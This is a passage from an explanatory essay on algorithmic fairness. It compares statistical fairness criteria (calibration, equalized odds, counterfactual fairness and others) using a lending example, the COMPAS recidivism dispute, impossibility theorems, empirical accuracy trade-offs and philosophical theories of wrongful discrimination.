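The lender satisfies predictive parity, since 90 percent of approved applicants repay in both groups. The formula resembles equal opportunity with Y and Ŷ swapped, so it compares the share of approved applicants who are good borrowers rather than the share of good borrowers who are approved. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) also requires the matching equation for refusals. The lender would fail this stricter version, because 40 percent of the people it refuses in A would have repaid, compared with 23 percent in B.

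Calibration within groups applies to scores. Suppose the model scores each applicant by estimating their chance of repaying, and the lender approves everyone who scores at least 80 percent.

| Score | Decision | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Approve | 400, of whom 380 would repay | None |
| 90% | Approve | None | 400, of whom 360 would repay |
| 85% | Approve | 400, of whom 340 would repay | None |
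| 40% | Refuse | 200, of whom 80 would repay | 200, of whom 80 would repay |
| 15% | Refuse | None | 400, of whom 60 would repay |

These scores produce exactly the totals in the first table. They are calibrated if, for every score s that appears in a group, the share of people with that score who would repay is s:

P(Y = 1 | A, S = s) = s and P(Y = 1 | B, S = s) = s

The model passes. Of the people who score 40 percent, for example, 80 out of 200 would repay in each group.

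Scores can be calibrated even when predictive parity fails. If the lender raises its cut-off to 88 percent, it approves 400 people in A, of whom 95 percent repay, and 400 in B, of whom 90 percent repay. This violates predictive parity, but the scores haven't changed, so they are still calibrated. Calibration can also fail while predictive parity holds. If the lender went back to its original decisions but recorded a score of 70 percent for everyone it approved, 90 percent of them would still repay in each group, but their scores would be too low. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, distinguish calibration from a weaker condition, predictive equity, which requires only that people with the same score repay at the same rate in each group, whatever that rate is.

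Calibrated scores can contain little information about individuals. Stewart and colleagues give an example in which everyone receives the average for their group. In the lending example, everyone in A would score 80 percent and everyone in B 50 percent. Both scores are calibrated, and with a cut-off of 60 percent, the lender would approve all of A and none of B.

Base rate tracking, which Eva proposed in 2022, looks only at averages. The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the predicted outcome, in this case repayment. The criterion requires the average score to differ from the base rate by the same amount, and in the same direction, in each group:

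average score in A − base rate in A = average score in B − base rate in B

Put another way, the gap between the groups' average scores must equal the gap between their base rates. Eva divides this into two demands, that the gap in scores be no larger than the gap in base rates and that it be no smaller. The second would rule out giving women and men the same average risk score if women reoffend less.

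In the example, the average scores are 80 percent in A and 50 percent in B, the same as the base rates, so the model satisfies base rate tracking. Stewart and colleagues prove that every calibrated model does. An uncalibrated model can satisfy it too. If everyone's score were 10 points lower, the averages would be 70 and 40 percent. The gap would still be 30 points, but the scores would no longer be calibrated. They would also fail a version of base rate tracking that uses ratios instead of differences.

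The lender's decisions fail base rate tracking even though its scores pass. If approval counts as a score of 100 percent and refusal as 0, the two groups' average scores are 80 and 40 percent. This 40-point gap is larger than the 30-point gap in base rates, so the cut-off has exaggerated the difference between the groups. *Reevaluating COMPAS* applied base rate tracking to a real tool, which US courts use to predict reoffending. It found significant deviations, although the tool satisfies predictive parity and a weak form of calibration.

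Equalized odds also has a version for scores, which requires people with the same outcome to have the same average score in each group. The model fails this test because good borrowers average 85 percent in A and 73 percent in B, while defaulters average 59 percent in A and 27 percent in B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibrated scores can satisfy this version only in special cases.

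### Treating similar people alike

Hardt and colleagues call criteria like these "oblivious", because they depend only on applicants' group, prediction and outcome. They prove that situations with different causes, which people might judge quite differently, can produce identical statistics, so no oblivious test can distinguish them.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, had already proposed comparing individuals instead. Their criterion, individual fairness, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Its formula uses two distances:

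D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how different applicants x and y are for the purpose at hand, from 0 to 1. Mx and My are their chances of each possible decision, and D measures how far apart those chances are. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between their chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70 percent chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 60 and 80 percent.

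An ordinary cut-off usually breaks this rule, because it approves one applicant for certain and refuses another who is almost identical. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow decisions to be partly random, so that the probability of approval can rise gradually. Refusing everyone would also satisfy the rule, but the lender may choose whichever scheme satisfies it at the lowest cost.

What the rule requires depends almost entirely on the similarity measure d. If d counts two applicants as identical when both would repay or both would default, then all applicants who would repay must have the same chance of a loan as each other, and so must all those who would default. This is equalized odds. If d instead matches applicants by rank within their group, so that the tenth-best applicant in A counts as identical to the tenth-best in B, the rule produces demographic parity. Dwork and colleagues note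 that some colleges already adjust for disadvantage in a similar way, by adding points to certain applicants' test scores.

Dwork and colleagues would have a regulator impose the measure of how similar two people are, or a civil rights organization propose it. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and admit that justifying it is among the hardest parts of their framework. Even simple cases are difficult. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of an employer judging how similar two applicants are when each has a year of experience but one has a bachelor's degree and the other a master's. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests that sociologists, legal scholars and specialists in the field could help, perhaps by rating the similarity of a small sample of pairs. A sample cannot guarantee that the system treats every pair fairly,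 though a weaker guarantee is possible.

Dwork and colleagues also suggest that machine learning could help measure similarity by finding the traits that best predict the outcome. Eva objects that the algorithm that measures similarity is itself a predictive algorithm, so someone has to make sure that it is fair too. Using individual fairness to check it would require another similarity measure, which would need its own check, and so on indefinitely. Several equally accurate algorithms may also rely on different traits and classify different people as similar.

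This is a good argument against letting software set the measure. It is weaker against a measure set by a regulator, which people can debate and amend. Eva prefers base rate tracking, which applies the same idea to groups and needs no measure of similarity between individuals. But base rate tracking compares only group averages. If a lender swapped the scores of its safest and riskiest applicants within each group, the averages would not change, and base rate tracking would not detect the error. Eva therefore recommends using it alongside other group criteria.

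### Counterfactual fairness

Another approach is to ask what would have happened to the same person in a different group. The US Supreme Court described a test of this kind in a 2020 ruling, which *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) quotes: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Kusner and colleagues turned the idea into a criterion for predictive models. A decision is counterfactually fair if the applicant would have had the same chance of it as a member of another group:

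P(Ŷ(A) = 1 | x, A) = P(Ŷ(B) = 1 | x, A)

Ŷ(A) is the decision about an applicant as a member of group A, Ŷ(B) is the decision if the same applicant had belonged to group B, and x is everything the lender knows about the applicant. The lender can't look up Ŷ(B), so it has to calculate that decision from a causal model, a set of equations for how group membership and unobserved background factors produce the data.

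Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of a certain race like red cars more than other people do, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race.

Suppose a person's liking for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to that race. The insurer first infers the background factor, aggressiveness, from the data, so a member of that race with a liking of 3 must have an aggressiveness of 2. It then changes the person's race in the model, keeps the aggressiveness at 2, and recalculates everything that depends on race. The liking for red falls to 2. A price based on the liking would also fall, so it is unfair, whereas a price based on aggressiveness would stay the same. The insurer needs to know the driver's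 race to work out the aggressiveness, so deleting race from the data would make its prices less fair.

The researchers also tried the method on a survey of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from college grades and admission test scores. They assumed that race and sex affected all three, so they could not use the recorded grades or scores directly. One of their models estimated each student's underlying knowledge. Another used the part of each student's grades and scores that race and sex did not explain. These models had typical errors of 0.929 and 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that also used race and sex and 0.894 for one that only left them out. When the researchers changed students' race in their causal model, the predictions of the latter two models shifted. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had little effect on grades and scores. This comparison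 assumed that the researchers' own causal model was correct, so its results may not hold if that model is wrong.

Even a perfect forecast can violate counterfactual fairness. Suppose more people in group B default because prejudiced employers refuse to hire them. A lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would satisfy equalized odds but violate counterfactual fairness, because some of the people it refused would have had jobs and repaid if they had belonged to group A. Kusner and colleagues would base the decision on factors that group membership does not cause. In their model, those factors are also statistically independent of group, so predictions based on them have the same distribution in A and B. This helps explain the title of *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022), although the justification for equal rates differs between the two criteria.

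The main practical difficulty is choosing the causal model. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, even experimental data, but imply different outcomes for what would have happened to a particular person. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and what makes one close to ours. If experts propose several models, a developer can look for predictions that are approximately fair under all of them, but that doesn't help if all the models are wrong.

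### Can race or sex change while everything else stays fixed?

Some critics see a more basic problem than choosing the right equations. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, discuss a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments, and the overall difference arose because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. A causal analyst might draw a diagram with arrows from sex to choice of department, from department to admission, and directly from sex to admission. To measure the direct effect of sex on admission, the analyst imagines changing the sex on everyone's application while holding the department fixed.

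This works only if each arrow can change without affecting the others, an assumption known as modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that it is false for sex and race, which they compare to being Catholic. Going to Mass and accepting the pope's authority are part of what being Catholic is, rather than effects of it. If all Catholics stopped going to Mass and attended synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now. The argument concerns the category, so an individual Catholic may still skip Mass.

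They say the same of sex. People in our society regard mathematics as a male subject, and this is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. A world in which equal numbers of men and women applied to study mathematics would differ from ours in more than application numbers, because sex would also have a different social meaning there. How that world treated women might therefore tell us little about whether Berkeley discriminated in ours.

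Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also ask why it matters if a decision depends on sex. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational, and perhaps unkind. But because earlobes have no social significance, this differs from the wrong people object to in sex discrimination. The two would be more alike if society treated people with attached earlobes as unsuited to mathematics and steered them away from it. On this view, an analyst who separates sex from its social "effects" leaves out what makes sex discrimination distinctively wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would start with a diagram of what makes up the category of sex, then debate which ways of acting on that category are unfair. They acknowledge that the debate would still need a moral theory.

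Kusner and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which may be possible even if making them all at once is not. For instance, changing the name on a job application alters how an employer perceives the applicant's race.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends such experiments more fully. The paper responds to an earlier article by Kohler-Hausmann, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, which makes a similar case about race. That article imagines a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the sidewalk to let them pass. An anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would misunderstand the custom, because people are deferring to the rank. Weinberger agrees, but observes that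 giving a commoner a cape and stick, which changes a signal of the person's category but not the category itself, is still a good way to find out whether people treat Royals differently.

Paired tests with names work the same way. In an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, the names on the résumés mattered only because employers took them as signs of race. The researchers surveyed people beforehand to check that they read the names this way, and left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are more common among Black Americans but were not recognized as such by respondents. Weinberger argues that race can be a social construct and still be distinct from its signals. The value of an authentic painting is also a social construct. Although nobody can turn a forgery into an original, a dealer can list an original as a forgery and see how far the price drops.

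Weinberger admits the method has limits. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a version with the sexes reversed, and a male actor copied Hillary Clinton's words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked him more than they had disliked her, and some wondered why he smiled so much. But people interpret a man's smile differently from a woman's, so a fair comparison might have to change the smiling too, and then the other gestures. Weinberger concludes that the causal question no longer has a clear meaning when the list of signals has no clear end. The method also cannot separate the effects of race from those of class.

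The two sides partly agree. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, which is critical of causal studies of race perception, accepts that discrimination can be tested empirically but insists that such tests depend on a theory of what race is and a view of what counts as fair treatment. Weinberger concedes much of this, since holding an applicant's qualifications fixed assumes that an employer may fairly consider them. Weinberger also asks how the law could protect people from racial discrimination without some way to distinguish it from an employer's simple dislike of a candidate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's proposed diagrams do not supply a test for individual cases.

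Weinberger's reply supports paired tests more than it supports counterfactual fairness. Changing an applicant's name shows how an employer or a model responds to a signal of race. Kusner and colleagues' criterion also depends on what the applicant's education, job and income would have been if they had lived their whole life in another group. Weinberger sets that question aside, arguing that people usually mean something else when they ask whether an employer discriminated. A lender that wants to meet the criterion has to address the question with a causal model of the kind that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

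## Why can the criteria not all be met at once, and what does meeting one cost?

Defendants booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, usually answer a questionnaire. A program called COMPAS turns the answers into risk scores from 1 to 10, which judges use mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Race is not an input. In 2016, journalists reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, denied this, and the dispute started much of the research on conflicting fairness criteria.

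ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports figures for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. The journalists treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk label | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
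| Reoffended, but had a low-risk label | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a higher-risk label and reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica objected to the error rates in the middle two rows. A false positive is a defendant who would not have reoffended but may stay in jail because of the higher-risk label, and Black defendants faced this error almost twice as often as white defendants. White defendants benefited more often from the opposite error. Northpointe cited the last row, which shows that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups, so COMPAS roughly satisfied predictive parity.

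Both sets of figures are right because they measure different things about the same people. Northpointe calculated what share of the defendants labeled higher-risk reoffended, while ProPublica's journalists calculated what share of those who did not reoffend had been given that label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the principle "treat like cases alike" can support either measure, so it doesn't settle which to prefer. ProPublica replied to Northpointe that judges, the program's customers, may be content with its accuracy, but a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal would see it differently.

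*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error had raised the dataset's overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting the error changes the predictive values that Northpointe relied on, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* added a comparison that does not depend on base rates. White defendants who reoffended were 2.23 times as likely to have a higher-risk label as white defendants who did not. For Black defendants the ratio was 1.61, so the label was worse at distinguishing those who reoffended from those who did not. The response concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but the table shows the reverse: 59 percent of white defendants with a higher score reoffended, compared with 63 percent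 of Black defendants. A higher score raises the estimated odds of reoffending by more for white defendants, but from a lower starting point.

### Why unequal base rates force a conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the gap in error rates was no accident. In any group, the following equation holds:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the group's base rate and FPR is its false positive rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of positive predictions that are correct. Predictive parity requires PPV to be equal across groups. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the system identifies, or 1 minus the false negative rate.

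The equation follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the system correctly identifies TPR × pN of them. For each of these true positives, there are on average (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying these two numbers gives the total number of false positives, and dividing that total by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

The lending example from the previous section, where a false positive is a defaulter who gets a loan, provides a check:

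Group A: 0.8/0.2 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.90 = 0.40

Group B: 0.5/0.5 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.72 = 0.08

These are the 40 and 8 percent in the original table. Suppose the lender improved its model for B until PPV and TPR were both 90 percent in each group. The last two factors would then be the same in both groups, but p/(1 − p) would still be 4 in A and 1 in B, so the false positive rate would be four times as high in A. With unequal base rates, a system can satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds only in extreme cases, such as when it makes no false positives.

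The same reasoning shows how much of the COMPAS gap could come from differences in base rates. If, in both groups, 61 percent of the defendants given the label had reoffended and 65 percent of reoffenders had been given it, the false positive rate would still have been 44 percent for Black defendants and 27 percent for white defendants. Raising the cut-off from 4, which some critics thought too low, doesn't solve the problem either, since Chouldechova also found large gaps at 7.

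Unequal error rates matter most when the label brings a penalty. In a simple sentencing model that Chouldechova analyzes, the average difference in punishment is the gap in error rates multiplied by the extra time the label adds. If a court gave low-risk defendants one year and higher-risk defendants two, then at the COMPAS error rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 2.6 months longer than white defendants who would not. If the label led to extra support instead, the same gap would give Black defendants more help.

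### The same conflict in risk scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores with no cut-off applied. It concerns calibration within groups and balance, their name for the version of equalized odds that applies to scores.

Let x be a group's average score among people who have the outcome, and y the average among those who do not, on a scale from 0 to 1. If scores are calibrated, the group's overall average equals its base rate:

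px + (1 − p)y = p

Rearranging gives:

p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y

In each group, the total amount by which good borrowers score below 1 equals the sum of the defaulters' scores. In group A, the 800 good borrowers average 0.8525, so their scores add up to 118 less than the maximum of 800. The 200 defaulters average 0.59, so their scores also add up to 118. In group B, both totals are 135.

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. The equation makes y four times as large as 1 − x in A, but equal to 1 − x in B. Both relations can hold for the same x and y only if 1 − x and y are zero, so that every good borrower scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0. Unless prediction is perfect, calibration and balance can therefore hold together only if the base rates are equal. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so a judge who estimates risks by intuition faces the same limit.

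Demographic parity leads to similar conflicts. It requires scores to have the same average in every group, but calibrated scores have different averages in groups with different base rates.

### What the theorems leave open

Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all the conditions, but don't guarantee it. Suppose 20 percent of each of two groups would commit a violent crime if released. Everyone in one group has a 20 percent risk, while half of the other group has a 10 percent risk and half has a 30 percent risk. A court that detains everyone above 25 percent will detain nobody from the first group. In the second group, it will detain 44 percent of the people who would not have committed a violent crime. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, make the same point with simulated data.

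Improving one measure does not always worsen another. In the improved lending model above, the lender approves 450 of B's good borrowers and 50 of its defaulters. This raises the share of good borrowers approved in B to A's 90 percent and preserves predictive parity. The approval gap also shrinks from 40 to 30 percentage points, though the false positive rates remain far apart, at 40 and 10 percent. No theorem rules out these improvements, but the lender would need better information about B to make them.

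The theorems also concern exact equality, which few organizations need. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues allowed small gaps between groups and found many models that nearly equalized false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values at once, even when base rates differed moderately. They confirmed this on five real datasets.

For example, suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group have the outcome, and 400 of 1,000 in another. A system flags 400 people correctly and 100 wrongly in the first group, and 312 correctly and 96 wrongly in the second.

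| | First group | Second group | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 20% | 16% | 4 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 22% | 2 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 76.5% | 3.5 |

All three gaps are below 5 points, although the base rates are 10 points apart. This is compatible with an approximate version of the theorem, which Kleinberg and colleagues also proved. Under that version, all the gaps can approach zero only if the base rates become nearly equal or prediction becomes nearly perfect, but gaps of up to 5 points can allow a larger difference in base rates.

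Whether 5 points is small depends on what happens to the people affected. If a system's false positive rate is 5 percentage points higher for a group with 100,000 innocent members, it wrongly flags 5,000 more of them than it would at the other group's rate. In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) propose minimizing a weighted total of errors while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance of each other. Designers would have to state openly how much worse they consider one kind of error than the other. Wu and colleagues did not test the proposal on real cases.

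### What equal error rates would cost a lender

Suppose the lender keeps its original model and decides to give group B the error rates of group A. It must approve 450 of B's 500 good borrowers (90 percent) and 200 of its 500 defaulters (40 percent). Only 69 percent of the people it approves in B now repay, compared with 90 percent in A, so it no longer satisfies predictive parity. It still fails demographic parity, because it approves 80 percent of A and 65 percent of B.

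If each repaid loan earns 1 and each default costs 2, the lender used to make 720 − 160 = 560 from A and 360 − 80 = 280 from B. It still makes 560 from A but now makes only 450 − 400 = 50 from B, so its total profit falls from 840 to 610.

The loss comes from lending to people with low scores. At these prices, a borrower needs a two-thirds chance of repaying for the loan to break even. To reach its new targets, the lender has to approve all 200 people in B who score 40 percent, of whom 80 repay and 120 default, for a loss of 160. It also has to approve some who score 15 percent. The model's scores aren't quite good enough to produce exactly 450 and 200, but the lender can equalize the error rates at almost the same levels by refusing a few people in A.

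The next table shows the most profitable way to meet each criterion with these scores, assuming the lender can choose at random among people with the same score.

| Criterion | Approved in A | Approved in B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity (the original decisions) | 800 | 400 | 840 |
| Equal opportunity | 631 | 400 | 747 |
| Demographic parity | 400 | 400 | 620 |
| Equalized odds | 794 | 644 | 608 |

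The way of meeting equal opportunity or demographic parity that costs the lender least is to refuse more people in A, which benefits nobody in B. For equal opportunity, the lender turns away 169 people in A whom it used to approve, including 144 who would have repaid. A regulator who wanted to expand lending to B would therefore have to require more than equal rates. The calculation counts only the lender's profit, although a default can also harm the borrower.

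### How large are the trade-offs in real data?

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 Broward County defendants to estimate how much violent crime would rise if pretrial detention decisions had to meet each of three fairness criteria. They trained a new risk model that did not use race and assumed the county would detain 30 percent of defendants. The rule that prevents the most violent crime uses a single risk cut-off for everyone. Meeting a fairness criterion generally requires different cut-offs for Black and white defendants, so the county releases some people whom the single cut-off would detain and detains lower-risk people in their place.

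Equalizing detention rates across groups raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9 percent, and 17 percent of those detained would have been released under the single cut-off. Equalizing false positive rates raised violent crime by 7 percent. A milder criterion, equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions, raised it by 4 percent.

The single cut-off detained Black defendants at a higher rate than white defendants, 40 percent compared with 18 percent. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the rates were 32 percent and 14 percent. In these estimates, as in the model's own scores, a violent crime counts only if it led to an arrest. The analysis also assumes that detention is equally harmful for every defendant and leaves out alternatives such as supervision and social services.

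Trade-offs were much smaller in four projects that Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied. In each, an organization could help only a limited number of cases:

- A county in Kansas planned mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
- San Jose, California, had to choose which apartment buildings to inspect for safety violations.
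- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to support 10,000 students at risk of dropping out.
- The researchers imagined a program to help 1,000 classroom fundraising requests on the website DonorsChoose.

The original models identified people in need far more often in some groups than in others. In Kansas, for example, the share of people returning to jail whom the model had identified was at least 40 percent higher among white people than among Black people. The researchers set separate cut-offs for each group to equalize these shares without increasing the number of places, then tested them on later data. In all four projects, the share of selected cases that needed help changed by no more than 1 percentage point.

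The trade-off was probably small because places were scarce. When a program can help only the highest-scoring cases, many others just below the cut-off usually have almost the same need, so it can swap one person for another with little loss of accuracy. The lender had no such applicants in B, where the next-best after those scoring 90 percent scored only 40. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger trade-offs where resources are less limited or where the data predict one group's needs much less well. They also tested only equal true positive rates, so their results do not show that equalizing selection rates would involve as little loss of accuracy.

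Recent findings still differ on how common trade-offs are. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) found that making models fairer reduced accuracy on every dataset tested. The size of the loss depended on the data and on how far the original model was from meeting the chosen criterion.

Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, found almost the opposite for US property taxes. Counties tax homes on their estimated market value, but they often overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too large a share of the tax. The researchers used 26 million sales to build models for individual counties and measured fairness by how evenly the estimates treated cheap and expensive homes.

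The first test compared models that used only three features of each home with models that used more. Accuracy and fairness both changed by a statistically significant amount in 908 of 2,059 counties, and in 907 of those, both improved. A second test added census data about the neighborhood, excluding race, to counties' existing estimates. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and in 229 of those, both improved.

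The difference arises partly from how the researchers defined fairness. They asked whether errors favored expensive homes, so perfectly accurate estimates of home values would also be perfectly fair. By contrast, a perfect forecast of loan repayment would violate demographic parity whenever groups repaid at different rates. Accuracy and fairness can still conflict in property tax. Owners of expensive homes appeal more often, and correcting only the overestimates of their homes makes a county's values more accurate overall but the tax less fair.

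The other reason is that the counties had much room to improve. An organization that already makes the best use of its data must give up some accuracy to become fairer, or some fairness to become more accurate. One with a poor model can often improve both, which is also why it is worth searching for less discriminatory models. Smith and colleagues accept that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already work near the limit of what their data allow.

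A measured loss of accuracy may also come from a bad target variable. The Optum health-care algorithm predicted spending. If it had predicted illness instead, it would have been less accurate at predicting spending but better at finding sick patients.

### Do the theorems show that fairness is impossible?

Researchers sometimes call these results the "impossibility of fairness". Green and Hu (2018) object in *The Myth in the Methodology* that the impossibility is in balancing three particular statistics, and that calling this an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". They worry that the phrase encourages people to treat unfairness as inevitable and every choice of criterion as equally defensible. In their view, the theorems show that there are no easy answers, but do not rule out right ones.

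Their criticism applies more to how others have used the theorems than to the theorems themselves. Chouldechova wrote that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend a way of resolving the conflict. The proofs do show that an imperfect system cannot satisfy both calibration and exact balance when base rates differ, so nobody can reasonably demand both. But to conclude that such a system must be unfair, a critic would also have to show that fairness requires both.

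Green and Hu also argue that comparing groups leaves out much of what matters. COMPAS misclassified about 35 percent of all defendants in the journalists' data, which would be a concern even if the errors had fallen equally on Black and white people. The theorems also take base rates as given, but Green and Hu attribute the higher reoffending rate among Black defendants to a long history of discrimination, including segregation and underfunded social services. A calibrated score can accurately predict the results of that history, and a court that relies on the score may punish people for the discrimination they have lived through.

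## What makes a disparity wrong?

Philosophers developed most theories of wrongful discrimination with human employers and officials in mind, and some of these theories apply poorly to software. The theories also conflict, which is easiest to see by applying them to a single invented case.

Suppose a city's poor ethnic minority lives mostly in a few neighborhoods because landlords and banks once kept it out of the others. A mortgage lender uses a model to estimate each applicant's chance of default from income, debts, payment history and zip code, and refuses anyone above 10 percent. The model does not use ethnicity, its estimates are calibrated in both groups, and nobody at the lender is hostile to the minority. The lender refuses 450 of every 1,000 minority applicants and 200 of every 1,000 others. About a fifth of the people it refuses would have defaulted, so the 450 refused minority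 applicants include about 360 who would have repaid. One of them is a nurse who has never missed a payment. The model puts her chance of default at 12 percent, but if she lived across town it would be 8 percent and the lender would approve her.

### Harm

On harm-based accounts, discrimination is bad because it leaves people worse off. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who defends such an account in *Born Free and Equal?* (2013), gives more weight to harm when it falls on people who are already badly off through no fault of their own.

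Thomsen applies the idea to software, starting with a hospital model that classifies tumors correctly for 99 percent of majority patients and 95 percent of minority patients. If the developers cannot raise the second figure, they can equalize accuracy only by misdiagnosing more majority patients. That would hurt some people and help nobody, so Thomsen concludes that the inequality itself was not bad. Philosophers call this argument a leveling-down objection. On the harm account, the question is whether the hospital could have avoided the wrong diagnoses.

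If the lender could retrain its model to recognize more of the 360 good borrowers without misjudging anyone else, its refusals do needless harm. If no other model or human judge could do better for the minority, Thomsen would say that the model's unequal treatment does not harm them, however wide the gap is.

Often, though, an organization can help one person only by turning down another. Thomsen imagines a university with 100 places. Retraining its admissions model changes who gets in but not how many people it rejects, so the total harm seems to stay the same even if most of those rejected belong to a minority. Thomsen calls this the "musical chairs" objection and replies that the same rejection hurts some people more than others. An applicant with no savings loses more than one whose parents can help. If unequal treatment becomes public, it can also stigmatize a whole group, including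 members who never applied.

This reply works only where the minority is more vulnerable, and applying it requires facts about applicants' lives that a lender may not have. Thomsen accepts that developers will often lack this information and asks only that they minimize harm as best they can.

Discrimination that hurts nobody is harder for the harm account to explain. Thomsen cites Lippert-Rasmussen's example of an employer in Nazi Germany who refuses to hire Jews, some of whom emigrate as a result and survive. The employer has left those who emigrated better off, but still seems to have wronged them. A defender of the harm account could reply that the employer's attitude was vile even though the refusal happened to help them. Thomsen claims only that harm explains much of what is bad about algorithmic discrimination, and leaves room for other wrongs.

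### Disrespectful attitudes and demeaning treatment

Some philosophers think the employer's attitude makes the refusal wrong. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson 2021) refers back to an earlier book, *Discrimination and Disrespect*, which focused on failures to respect people's equality or autonomy. A decision-maker can fail in this way by giving some people's interests less weight than others', or by ignoring people's capacity to shape their own lives. Either failure is wrong even if the victim ends up better off.

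Thomsen objects that accounts based on mental states fit software poorly, because software has none. One reply is that these accounts can apply to the people who chose the model. Suppose the managers know that it rejects hundreds of good minority borrowers, and would have investigated at once if the borrowers had come from the majority. They would be giving the minority's interests too little weight. But nothing in the case as described shows such indifference. If the managers looked hard for a better model and found none, such accounts give little basis for criticizing them.

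Deborah Hellman's *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) focuses on an act's social meaning instead of what anyone thinks. Reinhardt's *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?* quotes its central claim: "Discrimination is wrong when it demeans." In Hellman's example, South African prisons under apartheid made black prisoners wear shorts while white and Asian prisoners wore long pants. Shorts suited the climate, but in the British upper-class tradition they were clothes for small boys, so the rule treated black men as children. It was demeaning whether or not the prisoners were worse off or felt insulted.

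Reinhardt finds this account especially suitable for algorithms. People often don't know how software has classified them, so they may have no chance to feel insulted, and a demeaning pattern can emerge from harmless-looking data without any developer intending it.

What counts as demeaning varies with the social context, so Reinhardt asks why demeaning someone should be wrong in every context. Hellman answers that it violates people's moral equality. Reinhardt turns to Immanuel Kant's duty to respect others, which forbids acting as if they lacked human dignity but doesn't require anyone to feel admiration for them. Since each person is owed this respect however others are treated, Reinhardt sees no need to compare groups and thinks the shorts would have demeaned black prisoners even if white prisoners had worn them too. That seems doubtful, because much of the insult came from allowing other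 prisoners to dress as adults.

It is also less clear what a credit score expresses. A refusal based on income may carry no message about a group, but one based on zip code could in a city where banks once redlined minority neighborhoods, because residents might reasonably take it as the old judgment about people like them. On Hellman's account, the lender's use of zip codes could therefore be wrong even if an equally large disparity that arose from income would be acceptable.

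### Subordination, freedom and basic goods

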